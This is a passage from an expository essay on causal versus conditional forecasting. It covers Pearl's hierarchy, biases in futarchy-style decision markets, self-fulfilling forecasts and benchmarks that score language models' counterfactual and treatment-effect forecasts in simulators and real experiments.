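The sign-reader's rule was correct about towns whose water was clear without a filter. Among those towns, P(outbreak | clear water) is 0.1, because clear water was a reliable sign of clean water. But a filter makes water clear whether or not it is clean. To find P(outbreak | do(clear water)), average over all the towns, half of them contaminated:

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3.

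Stirring harmless clay into every town's water would also give an outbreak probability of 0.3, although P(outbreak | cloudy water) is 0.5. Outbreaks are 40 percentage points more likely in towns with cloudy water than in towns with clear water, but changing the cloudiness has no effect on them.

Contamination is a confounder because it causes both cloudiness and outbreaks. The causal model accounts for this by giving each variable a probability that depends only on its direct causes. The model therefore has a probability for contamination, one for cloudiness given contamination, and one for an outbreak given contamination. A filter replaces only the probability for cloudiness.

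### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about causes into three levels, which *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes as seeing, doing and imagining.

| Level | Activity | Question about the towns |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | How likely is an outbreak where the water is cloudy? |
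| Intervention | Doing | How likely is an outbreak if the town installs a filter? |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | This contaminated town had an outbreak. Would it have escaped with clean water? |

Complete knowledge of one level usually doesn't answer every question at the next. For example, experiments might establish that 50 of 100 towns with contaminated water have an outbreak, and that only 10 of the 100 would if their water were clean. If those 10 are all among the 50, clean water would have prevented 40 of the 50 outbreaks, or 80%. If they are 10 other towns, where changing the supply somehow causes an outbreak, clean water would have prevented all 50. The experiments are consistent with any share between 80% and 100%.

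Data from the first level don't determine the answers at the second level either. Suppose the germs live on the particles that make the water cloudy, so a filter would remove both. This model fits the old record of the 200 towns exactly as well as the original one, but it predicts 20 outbreaks instead of 60 after the filters are installed. More years of the same data wouldn't show which model is right. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all causal systems, data from one level do not determine the answers at higher levels. Here "almost all" means that the exceptions would have probability zero if someone picked a system's parameters at random.

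People can learn about causes from passive observation, but only by adding assumptions about what affects what. If the health officer knows that cloudiness is harmless, the officer can calculate the 0.3 from the old record.

These assumptions aren't enough on their own either. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) states as a corollary that if a model has the observed frequencies wrong, its answers about interventions aren't guaranteed to be correct. A forecaster who draws every causal arrow correctly, but believes that outbreaks hit 20% of contaminated towns, would expect a treatment plant to prevent 10 outbreaks per 100 contaminated towns when it would prevent 40. The paper tested language models on US statistics about subjects such as health, income and crime, and they did poorly overall. Such a model may still get some causal answers right, and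 someone who has run a randomised trial can learn an effect directly.

### The dispute over conditional markets

Confusing the first two levels can lead people to make bad decisions based on forecasts. In a conditional prediction market, traders get their money back unless a stated event happens, so the price estimates a conditional probability. The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations use such prices to choose between actions, an idea he later called futarchy when applied to government. For example, a company's board could compare the share price traders expect if it dismisses the chief executive with the price they expect if it doesn't.

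The blogger dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, objected that prices in conditional prediction markets have the same problems as any observational study. In 2022 one market gave an 18% chance of someone launching a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and an implied 5.4% chance if it didn't. A no-fly zone might well cause escalation, but declaring one would also reveal that NATO's leaders were aggressive, and so likely to take other dangerous steps. Traders should take both into account, so the difference between the prices can exceed the effect of the no-fly zone.

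Betting on events well after the decision removes the problem of a falling share price causing the dismissal, but it doesn't remove confounders. If a billionaire who hates the chief executive has bought the company and may ruin it out of spite, the dismissal is evidence that the billionaire will do so, even if the chief executive is terrible.

Hanson's usual answer is to let the market decide. Dynomight replied with a two-coin example. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price at the close, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refund bets on the other coin. A day before the close, everyone learns which way coin B always lands.

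A contract on B should cost more than one on A, although B is less likely to land heads. If B turns out to be the good coin, its price rises, the organiser flips it and the contract pays $1. If it turns out to be the bad one, the organiser flips A and the buyer gets a refund. The fair price *U* therefore satisfies

*U* = 0.59 × $1 + 0.41 × *U*,

which gives $1. Allowing a 10% chance that the organiser flips the wrong coin lowers it only to about $0.93.

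Bolton Bailey ran this market on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. Traders pushed B's price to about 90%, far above A's, as dynomight had predicted. But the price was accurate once they learned what B was, so the early bias didn't have to cause a bad decision. Choosing after learning this gives an 84% chance of heads, better than choosing either coin blindly.

Dynomight then described a version in which the bias can last until the decision. Each day, the organiser has a 1 in 30 chance of closing the market and the same chance of revealing B. Either is equally likely to come first, so if traders expect B to have the higher price when the market closes early, its fair price satisfies

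*U* = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 + 0.41 × *U*),

or about $0.74. If the market closes before the reveal, the organiser flips B. This costs only 1 percentage point against a 60% coin, but the organiser would make the same choice if A landed heads 70% of the time.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that both versions produce biased prices. He says the bias arises when traders set prices, new information appears, and then someone decides. He had listed this "decision selection bias" among the problems of such markets in his 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*. His remedies are to let people with inside information trade and to announce the decision just before making it. When the timing is uncertain, he would hold a separate market before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options.

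The reasoning behind these remedies is sound. If the decision depends only on information already in the price, traders learn nothing new from it, so the conditional and causal probabilities are equal. No one knows how often real markets come close to this. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson calls the problem rare based on hypothetical examples, and writes that he hopes to run laboratory experiments.

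*futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the bias would arise even if the market had full control. Its example is a proposal to build a giant bronze bull in Times Square for half a billion dollars. If traders believe that the market would approve such a waste only in a strong economy, approval becomes a sign of strength, the price conditional on approval rises, and the market approves the bull. This shows that such a belief could sustain itself, but not that traders would come to hold it. The essay also cites conditional markets inside Ford on whether customers would like new car features. These markets were far too optimistic when their prices were in the low and middle ranges. The essay admits that this evidence is limited, because Ford never showed some of the features to customers and may have cancelled those bets.

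Dynomight has shown that a conditional price isn't generally a causal estimate, even when the market's prices determine the decision, and one experiment confirmed the predicted bias. Neither side has measured how large the bias is in ordinary business or government decisions.

### Randomising some decisions

Dynomight's most reliable remedy is to make some decisions at random. Before the market opens, the organiser promises to roll a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, everyone gets a refund and the organiser may decide however they like, including by using the prices. If it lands on 20, the bets count and a coin toss determines the action. Confounders can't influence the toss, so among the bets that count, the conditional probability equals the causal one. In the two-coin example, a contract on B would be worth $0.59 and one on A $0.60.

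The bets must count only after a random decision. If the organiser made 5% of decisions at random but let all bets on the chosen coin count, B's fair price in the first version would still be about $0.98. Hanson's suggestion to reject at random 5% of the changes that the market would have accepted has the same problem. The market's prices would properly estimate the effect of rejection only if traders could bet specifically on those random rejections.

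Random choices also remove an incentive to misreport probabilities. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish on time. The market gives A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance, but an expert believes A's chance is 70%. If the expert reports this, the manager still hires B, and the expert earns nothing for correcting A's figure. The expert does better by also pushing B's figure below 70%, so that the manager hires A.

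Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can make honest reporting each expert's best strategy only if every action has some chance of being chosen. Their method divides the expert's score by the chosen action's probability of being chosen. If an action with a 5% chance is chosen, the expert receives 20 times the usual score. The expected payment is therefore the same for every action, and the expert gains nothing by steering the decision. The organiser could have to pay more as an action's chance of being chosen gets smaller.

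Without such scaling, rare randomisation encourages manipulation. The essay on the bronze bull considers a contractor seeking a government contract in a market where bets count only 1% of the time and officials usually follow the prices. The contractor could afford to risk about 160 times the contract's value on propping up its own price, while honest traders would have little to gain from correcting it. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) scores experts on observable proxies for the consequences to avoid deliberately choosing bad actions, but this depends on finding good proxies. Random decisions also produce outcomes that a tester can use to score causal forecasts.

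### Does success under change require a causal model?

The filters made the sign-reader fail because it had no causal model. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a kind of converse, that an agent who copes well with enough different changes must have learned a causal model. Their agent sees some facts, is told how someone has changed the environment, and chooses an action without practising first. Its regret is how much worse it does on average than the best possible choice would.

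A health officer with a mobile clinic illustrates the proof. Sending the clinic costs 0.2 and saves 1 if there is an outbreak, which the clinic can treat but not prevent. The officer should send it when the probability of an outbreak exceeds 0.2. Suppose someone contaminates a town's water and then, with a known probability *s*, blocks any outbreak. An officer who always makes the best choice stops sending the clinic when *s* passes 60%. An outsider who sees only this switch can work out that the officer puts the probability of an outbreak in a contaminated town at 0.2/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5. Other mixtures of interventions reveal the remaining probabilities. If clouding or clearing the water never affects the officer's choice, the outsider can also infer that no arrow runs from cloudiness to outbreaks.

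If the agent's choices are optimal under all such changes, this method recovers the exact causal model of everything that affects the agent's success. If its regret is small, the method recovers an approximate model, which may miss weak causal links and has errors roughly proportional to the regret. Richens and Everitt also prove that an approximately correct causal model is enough to keep regret low.

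The theorem applies only to an agent that performs well under interventions on every relevant variable, including ones it can't observe, so good performance after two or three changes implies much less. The proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. That assumption fits forecasting better than governing, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend further. The agent has "learned" a causal model only in the sense that an outsider could reconstruct the model from its choices, even if the agent can't draw the model's causal arrows or explain them.

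How much causal structure helps depends on what changes and what the model can observe. In *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020), a model with the correct causal direction adapted much faster after an intervention on the cause, but in some settings the model with the reverse direction adapted faster after an intervention on the effect. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026), giving a model the correct causal graph brought no direct improvement when the model could observe everything, but limited its errors when part of the environment was hidden.

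### Calibration in several environments

A tester who can't intervene can sometimes compare a forecaster's calibration in different places instead. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, consider a program that gives patients in two hospitals a 90% chance of being ill. If 85% of those patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in the other, the program may be calibrated overall, but it probably relies on something whose link to illness varies between hospitals. For lung cancer, this could be the marks technicians put on X-rays.

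The filters would show up in the same way. Suppose a second region also has 100 contaminated and 100 clean towns, but only half of the contaminated ones have filters. The sign-reader gives 150 towns there a probability of 0.1, and 35 of them (23%) have outbreaks. In the first region, before it had filters, 10% of the towns given 0.1 had outbreaks.

Wald and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, a forecaster that is calibrated in enough environments must ignore all such unstable signs. In one of their results, the forecaster uses a weighted sum of its evidence. Each piece of evidence follows a bell curve, and the curves for the unstable signs change position and spread between environments. If the forecaster is calibrated in more than twice as many environments as there are unstable signs, it must give each of those signs zero weight. Ten unstable signs would therefore require at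 least 21 environments. The environments must also differ in sufficiently varied ways, since a tester could not learn about the effect of filters from a hundred regions that have none.

The result assumes that there are no hidden variables and that the environment doesn't affect the outcome directly. If people in one region had better immunity, even the mechanism forecaster would be miscalibrated there, so a forecaster can fail this test despite having the right causes. A forecaster can also pass without relying on causes. An infection visible on a chest X-ray is an effect of lung cancer, but if cancer produces it equally often in every hospital, a program can rely on it and stay calibrated everywhere. A forecaster who says 0.3 for every town also passes in any region where 30% of towns have outbreaks.

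### When signs are enough

Many forecasts need no causal model. Before the filters, a health officer could rely on cloudiness to decide where to send the clinic. The clinic treats patients but doesn't change whether an outbreak happens, so the officer needs P(outbreak | cloudy water), not the effect of changing the cloudiness. Using only causes as predictors would often make forecasts worse. For example, a doctor who ignored fever because it is an effect of infection would miss many infections.

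A sign is safe to use if whatever links it to the outcome stays the same and the decision changes neither the sign nor the outcome. A record of good calibration gives some evidence that the link has been stable in the past. Whether it will last is partly a causal question, since a new filter, law or medicine can break it. People may also break it because they know about the forecast. For example, if the government paid towns for low outbreak forecasts, and the forecasts depended on cloudiness, towns could collect the money cheaply by installing filters.

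### Forecasts that change the outcome

Publishing a forecast is an intervention too. *Why the Future Is Not Trading* (2026) distinguishes events that a market's published price can affect, such as elections, from events it doesn't affect, such as the weather. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) likewise gives the example of voters who react to an election forecast.

Suppose a contaminated town has a 0.5 chance of an outbreak if nobody publishes a forecast. If someone publishes a forecast *p*, some residents boil their water, and the chance falls to 0.5 − 0.4*p*. A forecaster who announces 0.5 lowers it to 0.3, so the forecasts will look too high over many such towns, even though the warnings worked. The forecast that remains correct after publication satisfies

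*p* = 0.5 − 0.4*p*,

which gives about 0.36. Finding it in advance requires a causal model of how residents respond.

At least one such self-consistent forecast exists if the response changes smoothly with the forecast, but there may be none if the response changes suddenly. Suppose everyone boils their water when the forecast is 0.3 or higher, which lowers the chance to 0.1, and nobody does when it is lower, which leaves the chance at 0.5. Every forecast is then wrong. Foster and Vohra's forecaster stayed calibrated against any opponent by choosing forecasts at random, but that can't help here because residents see the chosen forecast before they act.

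There can also be several self-consistent forecasts. A bank might have a 10% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 50%, and a 99% chance otherwise, because a high forecast makes depositors rush to withdraw their money. A forecaster who says 10% is calibrated, and so is one who says 99%. The 99% forecast even has a better expected Brier score, about 0.01 instead of 0.09 (lower is better), because a bank run makes the outcome easier to predict. Proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts on the assumption that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. When it does, a forecaster can improve their score by publishing a forecast that makes the bank likely to fail.

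## How can causal forecasts be scored when history runs only once?

Suppose a contaminated town plans a treatment plant, and the mechanism forecaster says the plant will lower the chance of an outbreak from 0.5 to 0.1. The town builds the plant, and the year passes without an outbreak. A tester can score the 0.1 but not the 0.5, because nobody can observe the same town in the same year without the plant. The tester therefore can't directly check the plant's predicted effect, which is the difference between the two probabilities.

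Adding more towns doesn't fix this by itself, since the towns that build plants may differ in other ways from those that don't.

*What if Tomorrow is the World Cup Final?* (2026) proposes a measure that doesn't need the missing outcome. It checks whether a forecast fits both the past data and the stated condition. Like other consistency checks, this can expose a forecaster who ignores the condition, but it can't show whether 100 plants would prevent 40 outbreaks or 4. To measure accuracy, the tester has to see the missing outcome in a simulation, or estimate it from an experiment or a policy change.

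### Counterfactual forecasts for intelligence analysts

A tester can save the state of a computer simulation, change one thing and run it again. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, used this idea in a programme it announced in 2017. After an intelligence failure, analysts often conclude that they would have avoided it if they had, say, double-checked their assumptions. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* points out that these conclusions depend on forecasts of what would have happened otherwise, and that hardly anyone had measured how accurate those forecasts are. In FOCUS, according to IARPA, hundreds of people predicted outcomes in complex simulations.

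Several research teams competed to develop the best method. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, one team included Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and some of their superforecasters. In *Developing an Adaptive Framework to Support Intelligence Analysis*, McDermott, Veinott and colleagues (2021) describe another team's five-stage method, which they adapted to five sets of questions.

*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) gives some of the few published figures. Teams of three spent 12 hours over six days answering 18 questions about how a simulated game would have gone if something had been different. Each member studied the background and similar past cases, built a causal model with at least five factors, made a forecast, and revised it after talking to the others.

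The researchers tested ten ways of combining the members' forecasts against a plain average. Including each person's earlier forecasts along with the final one worked best, lowering the error score by 0.0066. Giving more weight to people who had been accurate about what happened in the game raised the error by 0.0019. If that result is reliable, accuracy about what happened is a poor guide to accuracy about what would have happened. But the differences are tiny and have no margins of error. They also only compare ways of combining forecasts, so they don't show how accurate the teams were.

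IARPA says that FOCUS helped analysts answer such questions correctly, but it doesn't seem to have published accuracy results for the whole programme.

### Scoring against a thousand replays

*ForecastBench-Sim*, from November 2026, applies the same idea to 24 language models and three simulators.

| Simulator | What it simulates | Starting points | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropolis | Cities, in an open-source version of the game SimCity | 30 | Rare events |
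| FreeCiv | Five rival civilisations, in a game based on Civilization | 8 | Forecasts after learning a new fact |
| Starsim | An epidemic among 5,000 people | 4 | Infections after a vaccination campaign |

The researchers ran each world to a chosen moment and saved it. The models read a report on the world's state and history, then made their forecasts. To estimate the true probability of an event, the researchers continued the world from the saved moment about 1,000 times with different random numbers and counted how often the event happened. If it happened in 300 of 1,000 replays, its probability is about 30%, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points.

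Replays remove most of the luck from scoring. If an event has a true probability *q*, even a perfect forecaster has an expected Brier score of *q*(1 − *q*). *ForecastBench-Sim* subtracts this and reports only the excess loss, which for a forecast *f* is (*f* − *q*)². Suppose *q* is 30% and two forecasters say 30% and 50%. On a single outcome, the forecaster who said 50% gets the better score whenever the event happens, which is 30% of the time. With replays, the tester can immediately see that their excess losses are 0 and 0.04.

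For events with a probability of 5% or less, where the Brier score hardly separates good forecasts from bad ones, the researchers used the excess log score, measured in bits:

*q* log₂(*q*/*f*) + (1 − *q*) log₂((1 − *q*)/(1 − *f*)).

Saying 10% when the truth is 1% costs about 0.10 bits.

### Rare events

In Micropolis, 940 questions were about rare events, with an average true probability of 1.5%. Every model overestimated these probabilities, with average forecasts between 5% and 30%, though the more capable models did so by less. Sixteen of the 24 models beat a base rate taken from other cities. None beat a constant forecast of 5%, but using that forecast requires knowing that every question in the set is about a rare event.

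Part of this overestimation comes from selecting the questions by their true probability. In FreeCiv, the true probabilities of the rare events averaged 2% and the models' forecasts averaged 21%, but the base rate from other games averaged 17%. A base rate is only a count of past events, with no bias toward dramatic ones, so selection probably explains most of the gap in FreeCiv.

### Learning a new fact

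In the conditional test, the researchers gave a model a report on turn 60 of a FreeCiv game and asked it to forecast an event. They then gave it one true fact about turns 61 to 90, such as that a civilisation had lost three cities, and asked it to forecast the event again. They scored the second forecast against how often the event happened in replays where that fact was also true. The test covered 400 pairs of facts and events.

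On the 185 pairs where the fact mattered most, the models changed their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. On average, the new forecasts were very slightly worse than the old ones. Most of the damage came from 56 pairs where the fact and the question concerned the same quantity, as when a model was told that a civilisation had lost cities and then forecast its number of cities. On these pairs, 23 of the 24 models would have done better by keeping their original forecasts.

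No model beat a baseline that ignored the fact and gave the event's base rate in other games. The baseline's average excess loss was 0.064 and the models' was 0.119. Most of the models' error was already in their forecasts before they were given the fact, so this result doesn't by itself show that they failed to understand conditions. A forecaster who knew each event's true probability before the new fact and then ignored the fact would have scored 0.015.

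A sensible update can even worsen a model's score if its starting forecast was wrong. Suppose the true probability that a civilisation will have ten cities is 50%, and it drops to 40% if the civilisation loses three. A model that drops from 20% to 10% has updated by exactly the right amount, yet its excess loss is now 0.09, when staying at 20% would have made it 0.04. The models' forecasts in FreeCiv tended to be too low, so this probably happened often after bad news.

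These are conditional forecasts, because the cities were lost in the normal course of the game and the researchers didn't remove them. The vaccination test comes closer to a causal forecast.

### A vaccination campaign

In Starsim, the models received information about the first 20 days of an epidemic and forecast how many more people would catch the disease by day 40 or day 60. A separate prompt added that on day 21 a share of the population would receive a vaccine that cuts the chance of infection at each exposure by 95%. The researchers could run the epidemic with and without the vaccine from the same saved day. The table gives the median number of new infections by day 60 in two of the four epidemics.

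| Share vaccinated | Slowest epidemic (431 infected by day 20) | Fastest epidemic (3,994 infected by day 20) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,824 | 866 |
| 25% | 1,383 | 656 |
| 50% | 494 | 450 |
| 90% | 55 | 139 |

Vaccinating half the population prevents about 2,330 infections in the slowest epidemic but only about 416 in the fastest, where most people have already had the disease. A forecaster who assumed that vaccinating half the people halves the infections would be roughly right about the fastest epidemic and badly wrong about the slowest.

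All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. Their average losses ranged from 0.18 to 1.82, on a scale that adjusts for the length of the forecast, compared with 2.86 for the baseline. But the baseline is easy to beat, because ignoring a vaccine that nine in ten people receive causes a large error. At 25% coverage, where ignoring the vaccine causes the least error, four models did worse than the baseline. Twenty-two of the 23 models would have done worse by repeating their own no-vaccine forecasts, which is a better sign that they used the information about the vaccine.

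The no-vaccine forecasts were compared with a harder baseline, a textbook epidemic model. It divides people into those who can still catch the disease (*S*), those who are infectious (*I*) and those who have recovered. In a population of *N*, about *bSI*/*N* people catch it each day and *I*/10 recover, where *b* is the number of daily contacts multiplied by the chance of infection per contact. The report given to the forecasting models contained every number these equations need, and the equations' forecasts were within 12% of the true median each time. Only 7 of the 24 forecasting models beat them. *ForecastBench-Sim* doesn't make this comparison for the vaccinated epidemics, where a small extension of the same equations would have been a much harder baseline to beat than a forecast that ignores the vaccine.

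The scores also measure forecasts of what happens under vaccination, not forecasts of the vaccine's effect. In the slowest epidemic, a model that forecast 2,000 infections without the vaccine and 494 with half the people vaccinated would get the vaccinated median exactly right, but its estimate of infections prevented would be more than 800 too low. A tester could score the effect directly by comparing the difference between a model's two forecasts with the difference between the two sets of replays.

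A model might also react to the wording of a conditional question instead of its content. An earlier version of *ForecastBench-Sim*, from June 2026, tested this with a placebo, a condition that changed nothing. For the real conditions, the researchers edited saved FreeCiv games, for example by turning a civilisation into a republic, and told the model about the change. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 with no condition, 0.165 with the placebo and 0.360 with the real change of government. The wording alone therefore doesn't explain its response.

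The November results probably understate what the models can do, because the researchers requested the lowest reasoning setting wherever they could. In a small check on FreeCiv questions, more reasoning improved five of seven models, but not enough for any of them to beat a constant forecast of 50%. The models also saw only a report, while the replays started from the full saved game, so an excess loss of zero may have been impossible.

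### Does skill in a simulator carry over?

*ForecastBench-Sim* compares its ranking of models with three tests on real events. The rank correlation was 0.90 with Metaculus's leaderboard and 0.86 with Prophet Arena, which uses live market questions, but only 0.37 with ForecastBench. The ranking also had a correlation of 0.86 with Epoch AI's index of general capability. When the researchers adjusted for that index, the first three correlations fell to 0.59, 0.67 and −0.25, and none was clearly different from zero. The simulated worlds may measure forecasting skill that carries over to real events, but so far they have mostly reproduced a ranking that general capability tests already give.

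The researchers also found that the models' 75% quantiles were too low, both in the simulations and on real data. If a forecaster's 75% quantiles are calibrated, outcomes exceed them 25% of the time. In FreeCiv, at 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded them 56% of the time. The researchers then asked 28 models about measles outbreaks in US states, in seasons that began between 1928 and 1962. At 20 weeks ahead, the number of cases exceeded the 75% quantile 82% of the time, and all 28 models set it too low.

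So a simulator can point to a weakness worth looking for in real forecasts. But the measles questions involved no intervention, and finding the same weakness in simulated and real forecasts doesn't mean that skill carries over from one to the other. Neither result shows that a model that predicts a vaccine's effect in Starsim can do so in Texas.

Alexander makes a more modest case for simulators. Real events are harder to forecast than games, but the gap between a model's ordinary forecasts and its causal ones might be similar in both. Nobody has tested this. It may be wrong because a game's program determines everything an intervention does, and models have probably read about these games in training. A real vaccination campaign can change people's behavior in ways nobody has fully listed.

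### Experiments with unknown results

A randomised experiment can estimate an average causal effect without replaying history. Suppose a government randomly chooses 50 of 100 towns with contaminated water and builds treatment plants there. If 5 of those towns and 25 of the others have outbreaks, the plants reduced the risk of an outbreak by an estimated 40 percentage points. Because the government chose the towns at random, any other differences between the two groups are due to chance. If a forecaster predicted the effect before the results came out, the tester can score that causal forecast against the estimate.

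The estimate has an error of its own, with a standard error here of about 8 points. If *f* is the forecast, *t* the true effect and *e* the experiment's estimate, the expected value of (*f* − *e*)² is

(*f* − *t*)² + (standard error)².

Even a forecaster who predicted the true effect exactly would be off by about 8 points. As with replays, the tester can subtract this unavoidable error.

In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects. They had GPT-4 answer as a representative sample of Americans would after seeing each version of the material, and used the difference in its answers between versions as the predicted effect. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the combined forecasts of a group of people. *Predicting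 Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study with nearly the same effects, gave the correlation as 0.85. The correlation stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, so memory doesn't explain it. It was lower for another 606 effects from 15 very large studies, though still comparable to that of the combined forecasts of experts.

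But GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects, and correlation doesn't measure this kind of error. If every forecast were twice the true effect, the correlation would still be 1. Those forecasts would correctly identify the best of ten programmes, but they could make it seem worth its cost when it wasn't.

A model can closely match people's answers in an experiment and still get the treatment's effect wrong. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In experiments it had never seen, its answers matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than the original model's did. But if 50% of people support a policy, and 52% do after reading an argument for it, a model that predicts 51% both times is within a point of each figure and misses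 the effect completely. The title of *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) states the general objection.

Vivalt (2026), *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, directly tested how well newer models predict the size of effects. Vivalt gave the models the plans that economists had registered before their studies and asked questions such as how much a new pricing scheme would change the percentage of a shop's visitors who buy something. To compare different outcomes, Vivalt divided each effect by the standard deviation (SD) of its outcome. An effect of 0.1 SD would move a person from the middle of the distribution to about the 54th percentile.

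The table covers the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, and studies released since May 2026. The first column uses 862 questions from 21 papers. The second uses the 538 questions for which Vivalt could subtract the sampling error.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | Without sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |

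Astra's median error was 0.053 SD. Its skill relative to a forecast of no effect was 47% in the first column. Nearly 40% of its squared error on the smaller set of questions was sampling error in the experiments. The models also gave ranges meant to contain 80% of the results. For five of the six models, the ranges contained between 75% and 83%, and only the oldest, GPT-5.1, was clearly overconfident at 65%. Larger forecasts were still a little too large. When two of Astra's forecasts differed by 0.10 SD, the real effects typically differed by about 0.086 SD.

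To guard against leakage, Vivalt gave the models no web access and tested each only on papers whose results first appeared after its training data ended. Vivalt also searched for talks, abstracts and news stories, and removed papers whose results had come out earlier. The models were asked to report any results they remembered. They reported none for the papers in the study but did recognise some of the excluded ones, which suggests that asking them works at least some of the time. When Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those a model had predicted best, every model still predicted the remaining results more accurately than their average effect did.

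The main weakness is the selection of questions. Only 1,459 of the 14,103 questions from the registered plans had a matching result that could be converted to a common scale and that passed a check of the match. Those may be the easier ones, since models tended to do better on studies with longer descriptions. The baselines are also weak because they don't include human experts' forecasts of the same studies.

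These experiments are the best evidence so far that language models can forecast real-world effects, but they don't show that the models have a causal model of each case. Someone who had read thousands of experiments could learn that reminders usually do little and cash usually does more, and predict the results of most new studies without knowing why. That knowledge would be least useful for an intervention unlike any tried before.

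### Policy changes without randomisation

Governments rarely choose at random where to introduce a policy. Two studies in Vivalt's collection looked at policies that weren't assigned at random, one banning phones in schools and the other stopping people from buying sugary drinks with food benefits. Both used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that adopted a policy with the change in places that didn't. Suppose outbreaks fall from 30% to 20% of towns in a region that builds treatment plants, and from 30% to 28% in a neighbouring region that doesn't. The estimated effect of the plants is a fall of 8 points, the 10-point fall in the first region minus the 2-point fall in the second.

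This assumes that without the plants, outbreaks in the first region would also have fallen by 2 points. If that region had a drier year and outbreaks would have fallen by 6 points anyway, the plants prevented only 4 points' worth. A forecaster who predicted 4 would then be right but score worse than one who predicted 8. Subtracting the standard error doesn't help, because it allows only for chance, not for a wrong assumption. The tester can instead compute the score under several plausible assumptions and see whether the ranking of forecasters changes.

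Sometimes the tester wants to score forecasts for individual cases, such as each town's chance of an outbreak without a plant. Scoring only the towns that didn't build one can make an accurate forecaster look wrong if riskier towns are more likely to build. Suppose 80 of the 100 contaminated towns build plants and only 20 of the 100 clean ones do. The towns without plants are then 20 contaminated ones with 10 outbreaks and 80 clean ones with 8, a rate of 18%. If no town had built a plant, the rate across all 200 would have been 30%, so a forecaster who correctly predicted 30% would look 12 points too high.

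The tester can correct this by giving each town a weight of 1 divided by its chance of having no plant. That is 5 for a contaminated town and 1.25 for a clean one. The weighted number of outbreaks is

10 × 5 + 8 × 1.25 = 60,

or 30% of 200 towns, which is the right answer. The same weights work for a Brier score. They require that every kind of town had some chance of going without a plant, and that the tester knows everything that affected both the choice and the outbreaks. If officials built plants where they privately expected trouble, the weights would be wrong and nothing in the data would show it.

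Simulations can check such methods. *Prediction Under Interventions* tests its method on forecasts of how patients would fare if they were always or never treated. It estimates the forecasts' accuracy in two ways, with its own method and by using only the patients who happened to follow each strategy. It then compares both estimates with the accuracy in simulated data where everyone followed that strategy. This shows whether a method works when its assumptions hold, but not whether they hold for real patients.

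### Real conditional questions

Several companies already sell AI forecasts of what will happen if some condition is met, but there is little evidence on how good they are. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year before his November 2026 article and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. They seemed not to fully understand the idea of a condition. The institute doesn't seem to have published the test, so the size of the gap is unclear.

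The experts Alexander spoke to expected AI to improve gradually. They thought it was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person. The institute was working on a new benchmark that should give a better measure within a few months.

Forecasts on real conditional questions are slow to test because each can be scored only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 10% chance, about 100 of 1,000 questions can be scored. Good scores on those would show skill at conditional forecasting, but not at causal forecasting.

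Alexander describes a way to derive causal forecasts from conditional ones. A user asks an AI for a separate forecast for every combination of the other relevant facts, such as the state of the economy before an election, then compares cases that differ only in the action. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for people to forecast but easy for an AI. At least one company does something similar, but no study has measured how well it works.

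Holding more facts fixed doesn't always improve an estimate of cause and effect. A water treatment plant works by removing contamination, so a forecaster who compares only towns with equally contaminated water will conclude that the plant does nothing. Choosing which facts to hold fixed requires a causal model, and if the AI also makes that choice, its mistakes will be hard to see in the final number. In FreeCiv, a tester could find those mistakes by estimating the effect of a change from such comparisons, then checking the estimate by loading the saved game, making the change and counting the outcomes.

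## Does the stated reasoning produce the stated probability?

A forecaster who explains a forecast also claims that the stated causes affect the outcome and that the forecaster used them to reach the probability. Either claim can be false while the other is true. In the 200 towns, the storyteller does base the forecasts on local politics, but politics has no effect on outbreaks. Now suppose the sign-reader claims to test the water for contamination but only checks whether it is cloudy. Contamination does cause outbreaks, but the sign-reader based the probability on cloudiness.

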